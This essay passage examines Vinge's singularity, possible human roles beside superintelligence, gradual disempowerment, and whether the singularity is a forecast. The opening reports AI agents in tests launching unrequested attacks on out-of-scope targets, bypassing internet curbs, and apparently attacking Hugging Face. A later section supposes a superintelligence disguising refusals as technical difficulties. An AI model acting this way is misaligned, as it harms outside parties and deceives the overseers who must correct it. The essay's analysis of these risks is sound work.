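The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some of its safeguards switched off, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026). In a full simulation, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

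The rates count completed attacks, so they depend on skill as well as willingness. Two models that tried equally often would get different scores if one succeeded more often. Higher rates among more capable agents therefore don't by themselves show that those agents are less obedient. Completed attacks are still the right measure for someone worried about damage.

OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Vinge's competition argument suggests that a company would release its most capable model anyway. OpenAI's decision is some evidence that a system which exceeds its instructions is a worse product, or at least a greater liability. But one decision, made a few weeks after a public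 scandal, can't show what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it. The tests also show that a leading laboratory had built a very capable model without making it reliably obedient, which is the failure that Wiener and Minsky had warned about.

People could still stop these systems once they knew something was wrong. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached an outside chatbot despite limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training and tool-using work with its most capable models, as Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. None of the systems was a superintelligence, and nothing in these reports suggests that any could have prevented the shutdown.

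The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI could have switched them off at any time during the attack, but it did not yet know that it had a reason to.

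## What part people would play afterwards

If people can't count on a superintelligence to stay their tool, they need some other place in its world. Vinge's 1993 essay and the 1998 discussion of it suggest six:

- Extinct: nobody is left.
- Component: minds like ours survive as working parts of larger minds.
- Dependant: people live well because superior minds choose to look after them.
- Bystander: people carry on with their own affairs, and superior minds neither need them nor interfere.
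- Worker: people still do work that is worth more than it costs to keep them.
- Successor: people become the superhuman minds themselves.

Different people could end up in different places. Benford imagined a small group leaving everyone else behind, which would produce both successors and bystanders.

### Parts of a larger mind

Vinge remarked that extinction might not be the scariest outcome, then described a world with "plenty of niches where human equivalent automation would be desirable". Minds of human ability would run inside machines or handle the lower functions of a larger mind. Some would do nothing but process signals. Others would be very like people, but with a dedication "that would put them in a mental hospital in our era". He thought perhaps none of them would be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing left to what we call human.

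In this picture, humans, or things like them, become the tools. Vinge returned to the idea in his novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), whose villains use a controlled infection to turn people into obsessive specialists, whom they then build into their computer systems.

Human-like minds would serve as components only while they were the cheapest way to get a job done, which seems unlikely to last. An engineer who wants to filter a signal uses a chip and has no reason to add a general-purpose mind. But if people learn to copy brains before they learn to design minds, copies of people might for a time be the only general-purpose minds available. Hanson expected competition to push the copies' wages down towards their running costs. People alive today would become components only if somebody copied them.

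### The appearance of mastery

In the best singularity Vinge could imagine, people who stayed as they were would receive "benign treatment" and might even seem to be the masters of godlike slaves. He thought this was the most anyone could ask for, and he didn't offer it as a forecast.

People who controlled a superintelligence would usually get the same service as people who only seemed to control it. They would find out whether they were really in control only when they asked for something it didn't want to do, and perhaps not even then, since it could disguise its refusal as a series of technical difficulties.

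*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar condition, in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose influence over the direction of civilisation. They might keep formal authority long after it stopped having any effect. Under the paper's definition, the loss is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. Relying on machines or temporarily delegating decisions doesn't count. By this definition, an AI system's refusal of a request matters less than whether people can still replace that system.

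### Good's rule about inferiors

People who depended on a superior mind would need it to want to be kind. Its makers might build that wish in, but Vinge also mentioned a reason for kindness that any mind might accept, which he called Good's "Meta-Golden Rule" and paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He clearly remembered hearing of the rule in the 1960s but couldn't find the source, so he asked readers for help in his reference list. He left the rule out of the magazine version of the essay.

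Vinge discussed I. J. Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which says we should treat our inferiors as we would want our superiors to treat us. He called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, and said most of his friends didn't believe it, because "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate". The ordinary golden rule often benefits those who follow it, because people meet again and can return a favour or an injury. A chicken can't return a favour, and a superintelligence gains nothing from us by rewarding our kindness to chickens.

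Any payoff therefore has to come from further up. Suppose kindness to inferiors costs a mind an amount c, while bad treatment by its own superior would cost it b. Let p be the chance that it has a superior that treats others as they have treated their inferiors. Kindness then pays when

p × b > c.

If keeping people comfortable would take a millionth of a mind's resources, and a hostile superior could take all of them, then keeping people comfortable is worthwhile even if the chance that it prevents that loss is only slightly above one in a million.

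The calculation is less reassuring than it looks, because p is zero for a mind that is sure it has no superior. Even a mind that isn't sure has no obvious reason to expect a superior that follows Good's rule, rather than one that takes no interest or objects to the waste.

Vinge drew a more modest point from the rule, writing that if people managed to follow it, that might indicate something about how plausible such kindness is in this universe. The evidence so far isn't encouraging, since people slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year, mostly for food that many of them could do without.

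### Left alone

Nielsen defined "Dominant AI" as an AI that takes control of every area where people think it important to be dominant themselves. He considered this outcome highly questionable. He called the alternative "Limited AI", in which people would remain in charge of some parts of life, and those parts might stay as predictable or unpredictable as they are now.

Benford thought most of humanity would barely notice that a minority had moved beyond view. He expected the minority to have more trouble, since it would still have physical needs to protect from "outraged humanity". Vinge also mentioned a slow scenario from Moravec, in which old-style humans keep the Earth while "hardball competition rules elsewhere".

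All three pictures depend on superior minds not taking what people have. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models bargaining between people and AI mathematically and makes this condition explicit. If an AI can get what it wants without taking anything from people, they are no worse off than before when bargaining fails, but they lose if it wants their resources. It needn't use force, because it could outbid them for land, energy and materials.

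Competition for factories, mines and power stations would be fiercest at the start, when all of them would be on Earth and people would have had the least time to adapt. In the long run, the Earth might be worth little to a mind that could build in space, since the planet catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Such a mind might still take the Earth's resources for a small gain if nothing prevented it.

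In the extreme case of the same problem, people lose even the land and energy that keep them alive, and go extinct. Vinge quoted Drexler's remark that governments with nanotechnology might simply decide they no longer needed citizens.

### What an hour of work is worth

Max More expected people to stay useful, because even a superintelligence would need their cooperation. Economists argue more generally, from comparative advantage, that more gets produced when each job goes to whoever gives up the least valuable other work to do it, even if somebody else would do it better. People could therefore find work beside machines that surpassed them at everything.

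Suppose a person cooks 10 meals an hour and a machine cooks 100. Suppose the machine could instead earn $1,000 an hour designing medicines, and there are too few machines to do all the work. An hour of the person's cooking frees six minutes of machine time, which is worth $100. An employer would therefore pay up to $100 for that hour, even though the person works at a tenth of the machine's speed.

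Now suppose that anyone can add another machine for $5 an hour. Using a machine to cook no longer means taking one away from designing medicines. The six minutes of machine time now cost $0.50, so the person's hour is worth at most $0.50. Machine time has become less scarce, but the person and the machine are each as good at cooking as before.

In general,

highest wage = (person's output per hour / machine's output per hour) × price of a machine hour.

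The table applies this to three jobs, with invented figures for how people compare with machines.

| Job | Person's output as a share of the machine's | Highest wage when a machine hour costs $1,000 | Highest wage when it costs $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing medicines | 1/1,000 | $1 | half a cent |
| Cooking | 1/10 | $100 | $0.50 |
| Minding toddlers | 1/2 | $500 | $2.50 |

People have a comparative advantage in looking after toddlers, no matter what machines cost. But that only means childcare is their best job, and it might not pay enough to live on.

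The $0.50 goes further than it seems to, because cheap machines lower prices as well as wages. The machine cooks 100 meals for $5, so $0.50 pays for the cooking of ten meals, as many as the person cooked. But prices may not fall for things that machines need and can't multiply, such as land and raw materials. If a room costs $20 a day, a cook who works ten hours for $5 can't afford it, however little dinner costs. This is also a good objection to the hope that growth will make it cheap to support people.

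Working horses went through something like this. They kept a comparative advantage in some jobs, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to only about 3 million by 1960, because most of them no longer earned the cost of their feed. Unlike horses, people can own land, vote and insist on being served by other people.

### Living without being needed

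Some customers want a human to do the work even when a machine is more capable. Chess engines have long been far stronger than any human, yet spectators still follow the human world championship. People may also keep wanting human nurses, priests and singers. The wage ceiling in the table doesn't apply to such work, because no amount of machine time can replace it. But the customers need an income, and people who mostly sell services to one another can't use the proceeds to outbid machines for land.

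Ownership could supply that income. Owning the machines might not help much, because if anyone can add more of them, competition keeps their rent close to their cost. People who own land, energy or valuable patents would do much better, but many people own none of these.

The law could share the proceeds more widely. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for AI agents called the "A-corp", considers the objection that successful A-corps would accumulate resources and hasten people's loss of power. It answers that wealth can be redistributed, perhaps mainly to people who lose their jobs to automation. It relies on politics to address other losses of power, since people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

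*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* disputes that legal rights alone could keep such an arrangement going. Contracts and property rights support repeated trade only while an AI gains more from trading than from breaking the deal. Once it no longer depends on people, its gains from trading with them fall to zero. The paper accepts that a law would protect people if it still bound the AI after that point, so the disagreement is about whether such a law is possible.

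Existing societies protect people who can neither work nor fight, such as infants and the very old, which offers some hope that machines would protect humans. But the people who enforce the laws protecting these groups were once infants and expect to grow old, and a machine would have neither of those reasons to enforce them.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without any machine seizing power. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, competition will favour the companies and governments that let it do so. Each replacement may be reasonable on its own, but together they remove this reason to look after people.

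The conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), gives the example of a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits and so has little incentive to represent its citizens. AI may also give the state unprecedented influence over their culture, making it harder for them to organise and resist. The paper warns that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment, and that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions isn't enough. The process could even end in extinction, because people need a lot of resources to flourish. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, and wrote in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that humans would be unlikely to survive it for long.

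Oil states are a partial test. Governments that live on oil money instead of their citizens' taxes are often undemocratic, as the argument predicts. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can survive the loss of one incentive, at least when the state still needs its people in other ways.

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, guessed in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that gradual disempowerment was about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. He found it convincing only in versions that involved one of those two problems. He questioned why people would lose control if they owned the wealth and had loyal AI advisers to invest it. He also thought that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be very good, because people are often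 selfish and incompetent.

Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so people without wages would depend more on the state. Davidson objected that property already depends completely on the state. A defender of the paper rightly answered that someone who loses her savings but still has a job can recover, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

Kulveit also pointed to Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects money in the King's name although the King now has little say in how much it collects or what happens to the money. The example shows formal power outlasting real power, but it is a poor illustration of power slipping away unnoticed because, as a commenter noted, English kings lost much of theirs through a civil war, an execution and a revolution.

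Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a broader version of this criticism. He objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process down. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although the history of technology is full of conflict. He expects the anticipation of superintelligence to cause a rupture of its own, possibly before the machines arrive, and calls this a "social singularity".

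Opposition is likely, but people will lose their best means of resisting if they wait until they have become bystanders. Workers can threaten to strike only while someone needs their work, and soldiers can refuse orders only while the state needs soldiers.

They might also misread the early stages. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that before people compete against autonomous AI agents, they will probably compete against teams of people and AI. The losers would then see other people getting ahead, which would look like ordinary inequality.

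### What has happened to jobs

Vinge expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs. In 1998 he said that one symptom of an approaching singularity would be true, persistent technological unemployment, not just a shift of jobs from one sector to another.

Employment studies so far have had mixed results. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) did not find that AI was displacing workers in general, but it did find that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

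The 19% gap is relative, so fewer than 19% of the jobs may have disappeared. If employment in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 90 while employment in the comparison group rose from 100 to 111, the gap would be 19%, because 90/111 is about 0.81. Employers could also have cut junior hiring in these fields for other reasons, such as having hired too many people during the pandemic.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI chatbots and linked their answers to official records. They found no significant effect of the chatbots on earnings or hours in any occupation, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

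The two findings are compatible. Companies may keep their existing staff and hire fewer beginners, which would barely show in an average over all workers. The Danish study is also older and covers chatbots much weaker than the systems of 2026. Neither result suggests that the price of machine time already sets most people's wages. If it were starting to, one might expect to see the young workers' gap first, since beginners tend to get the routine tasks that are easiest to hand over to machines.

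### Joining the winning side

People could avoid all these weaker positions by becoming superhuman themselves. In More's view, closer integration of people and machines was the likeliest route to superintelligence and could spread quickly. This route, which Vinge called intelligence amplification, would keep people out of the weaker positions only if the human part of the combination still contributed something.

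Vinge proposed in 1993 that chess tournaments should admit teams of humans and computers, and Kasparov helped to organise such a match in León, Spain, in 1998. He had beaten Veselin Topalov 4–0 in rapid games a month earlier, but they drew 3–3 when both could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were skilled at managing the machines. According to *Modeling the Centaur*, mixed teams in such tournaments between 2005 and 2008 outperformed both the best people and the best programs.

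Chess engines have since become so strong that the human's contribution is hard to detect. In correspondence chess, players can use engines and take days over a move, and nearly every game at world championship level now ends in a draw. The people may add nothing, or both sides may already play so well that no improvement could change the result.

These results mix together how much a team could gain by always choosing the better of its members' moves and how much of that gain a person can identify. *Modeling the Centaur* separated the two questions by pairing Leela with Maia, the program that imitates human players. Always choosing the better of their two moves would in principle have produced a large gain, even though neither program learned anything from the other. But a chess expert choosing between them could identify only a small part of that gain.

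The choice of when to overrule an engine matters so much because a human partner helps only if more than half of her interventions are right, which gets harder as the engine improves. Suppose the engine makes a mistake in 1 position out of 100, and she overrules it in 5, which include its mistake half the time. On average she corrects 0.5 mistakes and adds 4.5, so the team makes 5 mistakes instead of 1.

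The same problem appears outside chess. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. This weakens the case for amplification that consists of giving a person a machine to consult. Vinge also had in mind a closer union, in which the machine becomes part of the person's thinking, and no experiment has tested that.

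#### Who would get to be a successor

One of Vinge's informal reviewers warned that amplifying human intelligence would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved over millions of years to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might turn out much kinder than an amplified person.

Sandberg was more hopeful about how new technology spreads. In the 1980s almost nobody but the rich had a mobile phone, so Swedes called it a "yuppie's teddy bear", but by 1998 a sizeable part of the population had one. He also recognised that if technology advances faster than it spreads, the differences between people keep growing.

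Suppose the poor always get a technology ten years after the rich. The rich are ahead by a factor of about 1.4 if the technology doubles in power every 20 years, but by a factor of 1,024 if it doubles every year. A runaway would therefore make even a short delay dangerous.

#### Whether the successor would still be you

Vinge had a deeper doubt about amplification, which applies even if everyone can have it. He thought that a mind that never grew could not live forever, because within a few thousand years it would only be repeating itself, like a tape loop. To live forever, a mind would have to keep growing. It would become everything the original was, "but so much vastly more", and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could then have with the soul it had once been.

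If a person's memory doubled in size every 50 years and filled up each time, then after 1,000 years her original life would make up less than a millionth of what she remembered. She might still care about it, as adults care about a few scenes from early childhood. But a being that kept so little of the person's outlook might feel no closer to unamplified humans than a separate machine would, so they couldn't rely on its sympathy.

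Chislenko thought the difficulty came from an outdated idea of the self. He called change beyond recognition "death forward", because even improvement can look like destruction, and he advised people to think of themselves as processes instead of fixed things. People already accept this to some extent, since they don't usually mourn the toddler who became an adult. But a toddler doesn't choose to grow up, whereas someone considering amplification would have to judge, by her present values, whether it was worth becoming a being that might not share them.

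## Whether the singularity is a forecast or a metaphor

A forecast identifies something people can observe, gives a time for it, and makes clear what result would show it to be wrong. "More than 10 millimetres of rain will fall in London tomorrow" does all three. A politician who says that a storm is coming may be describing the times well, but the storm is a metaphor, and nobody can check the claim by measuring rainfall.

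Vinge's statements about the singularity include both forecasts and metaphors. His 1993 prediction of superhuman intelligence within thirty years is a forecast, although a loose one until someone defines "superhuman". His 1998 statement, that such intelligence is plausible and that progress would become less understandable once it existed, is harder to test. No observation could refute the first claim, because something plausible may never happen. The second claim has no date, but people could check it after superhuman intelligence appeared, so it is a conditional forecast.

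### Where the image comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down. The function 1/x equals 10 when x is 0.1 and a million when x is a millionth, but it has no value when x is zero. *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay from October 2026, describes a singularity in astrophysics as the physical equivalent of dividing by zero, because the equations for gravity no longer make sense there.

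The best-known example of a singularity lies at the centre of a black hole, which forms when a very heavy star collapses. The event horizon surrounds the singularity, and not even light can escape from inside this boundary. The writer Stewart Brand explained the metaphor this way in *The Singularity*, an extract from his 1999 book *The Clock of the Long Now*, quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that at a singularity the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down.

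Most physicists doubt that anything in nature becomes infinite. They take the singularity as a sign that general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, fails there and that a better theory would describe what happens. Vinge said in 1998 that he had borrowed from relativity the idea of a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. He thought the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was that it suggests something becomes infinite.

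A model can fail without anything strange happening in the world. All lines of longitude meet at the North Pole, so a person standing there has no definite longitude, but the ice under her feet is ordinary. The claim that "our models" will fail is therefore vague without specifying which models. Vinge's argument applies most clearly to models that assume people do the inventing. For example, an economist who predicts technical progress from the number of human researchers will make wrong predictions once machines do most of the research.

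Ulam's obituary of von Neumann used the phrase "essential singularity", which is also a technical term in mathematics. The function e^(1/x), for example, has an essential singularity at zero. It grows without limit as x approaches zero from above, but shrinks toward zero as x approaches from below. If x can also be a complex number, the function takes every value except zero infinitely often, however close x is kept to zero. This behavior is a much better image of unpredictability than of runaway growth, but a single remembered sentence is not enough to establish whether von Neumann or Ulam intended that image.

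Peter McCluskey, another of the 1998 commentators, proposed calling the singularity "the transcendence" instead. He thought the idea helped people expect the future to follow an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line, but that the mathematical associations of the word "singularity" encouraged those with apocalyptic tendencies to expect a sudden vertical jump. Vinge liked the new name, but noted that people sometimes associate transcendence with religion.

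### Several claims under one name

In 1998 Bostrom separated three claims that people were making under the name "singularity": that progress would become almost vertical, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what followed. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom couldn't tell whether all three belonged to the definition. If only the first two came true, people could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about what it was like. Bostrom called this question purely verbal, but worth settling so that people didn't misunderstand one another.

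Two of Sandberg's three meanings, the prediction horizon and the transformation he called "transcension", partly overlap with Bostrom's. The other, an "inflexion point" where progress begins to slow, is nearly the opposite of runaway progress. Two people could therefore agree that the singularity will come in 2040 while one expects progress to speed up afterward and the other expects it to slow down.

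In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), Yudkowsky divided the field by its arguments:

- Accelerating change: technology improves along smooth, usually exponential curves, so people can predict roughly when it will reach important thresholds.
- Event horizon: minds greater than human will make the future impossible to predict.
- Intelligence explosion: minds that improve themselves will set off a rapid feedback.

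He observed that the three schools support one another in their modest forms but tend to conflict in their strong forms. If we can use smooth curves to predict what computers will be like decades after machines surpass us, then the future isn't hidden. Progress will also stop following those curves if machines improve themselves explosively. Evidence for one school can therefore count against another. For example, steady progress in computing before and after the arrival of human-level AI would support the first school and weaken the third.

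In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil set the date of the singularity at 2045 and expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Because this claim has a number and a date, it is closer to a forecast than most uses of the word "singularity". But Kurzweil accepted that growth would remain finite, so he was not describing a singularity in the mathematical sense.

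An exponential curve has no special point at which it takes off. Suppose a technology doubles in power every year. Over the next ten years it will gain 1,023 times its present power, while over the past ten it gained slightly less than its present power. The same is true in every other year, so the curve always looks steep ahead and flat behind. Kurzweil's date of 2045 marks a threshold he chose, which someone else could reasonably have put ten years earlier or later.

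The table applies the test for a forecast to each meaning.

| Meaning | What someone could measure | Date | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives | Machines' results against the best people's, across intellectual work | 2005 to 2030 in Vinge's version | No such machine by the end of 2030 |
| Vertical progress | The time world output takes to double, for instance | None | Nothing, until someone states a speed and a date |
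| Intelligence explosion | The time between successive generations of AI | None | Later generations taking longer than earlier ones |
| Prediction horizon | The accuracy of recorded forecasts | None | Detailed forecasts that still hold after superintelligence arrives |
| Accelerating change | Computing power per dollar | 2045 in Kurzweil's version | Computing power falling well behind the curve |
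| Inflexion point | The growth rate of a chosen quantity | None | Growth that keeps speeding up |
| Transcension | Nothing specified | None | Nothing |

Most of the meanings of "singularity" could become forecasts if someone supplied the missing parts, but whether a forecast came true would depend heavily on the measure chosen. In the email debate among Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan imagined people dissolving into a soup of thinking abilities that no longer belonged to separate individuals. If that happened, a novelist who could no longer write a story about them would say the singularity had come, while an economist might see only a modest rise in national income.

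Yudkowsky parodied the discussion in biblical style, with the singularity revealing itself to each man according to his profession. Vinge the mathematician learns that models break down, Drexler the nanotechnologist that people will control the structure of matter, and Hanson the economist that change will be rapid but knowable. Yudkowsky included himself as one who exalted intelligence because he loved it.

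Hanson had hoped to avoid this confusion by getting everyone to discuss Vinge's version. He gave up, complaining that Vinge meant only "big changes", and compared Vinge to Drexler, who in Hanson's account held dramatic opinions about the timing of nanotechnology but never defended them in public. Hanson was right about the 1998 statement by the test for a forecast, because an investor or a government can learn very little about when to act from a claim that "big changes" will follow an undated event.

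### The equation that reached infinity on a Friday

One published singularity was literal. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, at the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They collected 24 estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ and found that a simple formula fitted them to within about 7%:

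N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, the denominator approaches zero and the population grows toward infinity.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" argues that most species grow more slowly as they become crowded, because their members compete. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might overcome natural hazards better and grow faster. The paper's growth equation is the one used earlier for self-improving machines, with population in place of ability and an exponent e of about 1.01. Yudkowsky's original doubling calculation has an e of 1, so the two equations are almost the same.

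The formula passed some impressive checks. The authors calculated that Charlemagne, with the population data available to him, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought they could predict it to within about ten. For a while after 1960, the real population was even above the curve. Stuart Umpleby, who has collected the follow-up papers, lists one from 1987 called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

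| Start of year | Formula, in billions | Real population, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

The actual population fell below the formula's prediction in the early 1990s. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts the halfway point in 1994 and says the population was still ahead then, whereas IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it fell behind from about 1993. The disagreement is trivial because the two figures were almost equal at the time. The formula's prediction was soon far too high. About 8.3 billion people were alive when the predicted date, 13 November 2026, passed.

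#### Why the fit failed

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen pointed out that the population growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, almost as soon as the paper appeared, according to UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). Better medicine, hygiene and food had driven the earlier acceleration by keeping more children alive. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that as fewer children died, families chose to have fewer, and contraception and city life helped them do so. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

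According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the economist Javier Birchenall argued that the mathematics of the population formula was sound and that the mistake was to treat a passing phase as a universal law. Extended into the past, the formula also gives the absurd result that the population was one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

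A biological limit would have stopped the growth in any case. If a quarter of all people were women of childbearing age, each had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by 25% a year. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until its end date, so it passed 25% about four years before that date, in late 2022. The fit to past data didn't reveal this limit because real growth had always been far below it.

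The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, treats the failure as a singularity that was cancelled. More people had meant more technology, and more technology had meant more people, until the second link broke in the 1960s. He thinks AI might repair that link, because a company can't quickly turn its profits into more scientists, but it could buy more computers to do research. His explanation identifies which link to watch, which the fitted curve did not, but leaves open whether those computers would speed up progress enough to produce a runaway.

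#### A projection or a forecast

Von Foerster's population claim has a variable and a date, and a census could show it wrong, so it seems to pass all three parts of the test. But the paper's subtitle makes the claim conditional, since the population approaches infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over two thousand years. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't really believe in an infinite population but wanted to draw attention to the trouble awaiting any population that keeps growing faster. In 1962 he and his colleagues published a paper whose title contrasts "projections" with "forecasts". A projection works out where a trend would lead if it continued, without the forecast's added claim that it will continue.

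The exact day was partly a joke, too. It was von Foerster's 115th birthday, and the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. He argued that people should control population growth by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The rate is now slightly below that, although he had expected the cut to require measures such as heavy taxes on large families.

In 1998, Chislenko argued against Vinge by citing earlier extrapolations. People had extrapolated population, then energy use, then expansion into space, moving to a new trend as each one slowed, and had now reached computer memory and speed. He suspected that we pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, because that is when its growth is most impressive. To illustrate such extrapolation, he recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling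 every five years.

Vinge accepted that people do this, but thought computing was a special case because powerful hardware has a plausible connection with superhuman intelligence, which gives us a reason to watch it besides its steep graph. This is fair, since a trend with a known mechanism deserves more trust than a curve alone. But von Foerster also had a mechanism, and it was partly right for centuries.

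### A horizon that moves

Mike Lorrey, who took part in the email debate, argued that the singularity is only the limit of what a person can foresee. Someone approaching it would grow more intelligent and see further ahead, so nobody would ever reach it. He added that some people alive in 1998 already could not comprehend the civilisation growing up on the internet. Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" for a similar reason, because each observer has her own horizon, which moves as she does.

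Taken literally, a singularity that nobody can ever reach isn't a forecast, because no observation could count against it. But Lorrey's argument includes a testable claim about speed. The distance to the horizon in years is the amount of change a person can foresee divided by the pace of change. Suppose a forecaster today can see 20 years ahead and the pace of change then doubles five times.

- If her foresight also doubles each time, she can still see 20 years ahead.
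- If it grows by half each time, her horizon shrinks to 20 × 0.75^5, or slightly less than five years.
- If it doesn't improve, she can see only about seven and a half months ahead.

Lorrey is right only about the first of these cases. In the other two, the horizon moves closer, and an unamplified person would experience something very like Vinge's singularity even if her amplified neighbour didn't.

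Vinge granted that someone who became greater than human would be right to see the singularity as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" for two reasons. "Horizon" reminded him of earlier technological changes, which human minds had been flexible enough to absorb, and he expected this one to be much greater. "Horizon" also implies that the person who sets out is the same person who arrives. Vinge compared the change to an embryo becoming a child, and the embryo does more than travel to a place where it can see further.

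The embryo image is a good reply to Lorrey's picture of a traveller who always considers herself human. It is less helpful for deciding whether the singularity is a forecast, because an enormous change can also be gradual, and no one can name the minute when an embryo becomes a child. Vinge himself saw that the rival image, a horizon, has the advantage of suggesting that change continues instead of happening all at once.

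### A religious pattern

Several commentators thought the idea owed some of its appeal to religion. Brin placed it in a long tradition of hopes that human beings would rise to a higher state. People first relied on prayer, good conduct or mental discipline, and more recently turned to technical skill. His examples included eugenics, nuclear power that would be "too cheap to meter" and the space colonies of the 1970s. He said such hopes often came with contempt for existing society. Max More found in the singularity "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes", and Sandberg warned that people too easily treat it as destiny.

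Believers gave their critics some material. Brand reported that some enthusiasts had agreed on about 2035 as the date of what they called the "techno-rapture". In 1994 a writer in *Science Fiction Eye*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, described enthusiasm for the singularity as an illness whose victims dismissed genetic engineering as obsolete.

None of the three critics inferred that the singularity won't happen. Max More said that its attraction was a reason to examine it carefully, then criticised its assumptions about speed. Brin thought a singularity highly likely, partly because he believed weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that everybody was doomed without a rapid growth in wisdom, an alternative he found "too awful to accept". That is a reason to hope for a singularity, but it isn't evidence that one will come.

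Vinge didn't deny the resemblance. He told Brin he suspected he had entered the field hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need. He thought a researcher who denied having any bias was at least deceiving himself. He also noticed that Yudkowsky had argued that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge wrote that the same combination had helped spread many successful ideologies, whether or not their claims were true. But such claims are sometimes true, so people have to watch what happens and compare it with the possibilities they have imagined.

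He was right that a claim's resemblance to a religion doesn't settle whether it is true, but the resemblance does affect how much weight to give other people's belief in it. If many people would find an idea attractive whether or not it was true, the fact that many believe it is poor evidence for it. This doesn't weaken arguments about research speed or prediction, since anyone can check them without knowing who believes them.

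Brand was more worried about how the metaphor affects people. He argued that people who treat the world a few decades ahead as unknowable start to admire speed for its own sake, and to see conduct that once seemed reckless as "swift and decisive action". This could happen even if no singularity ever came. He hoped an early warning would help people avoid or soften the singularity.

### How laboratory leaders use the word

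In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. He also wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit", and described progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical to people looking forward and flat to people looking back.

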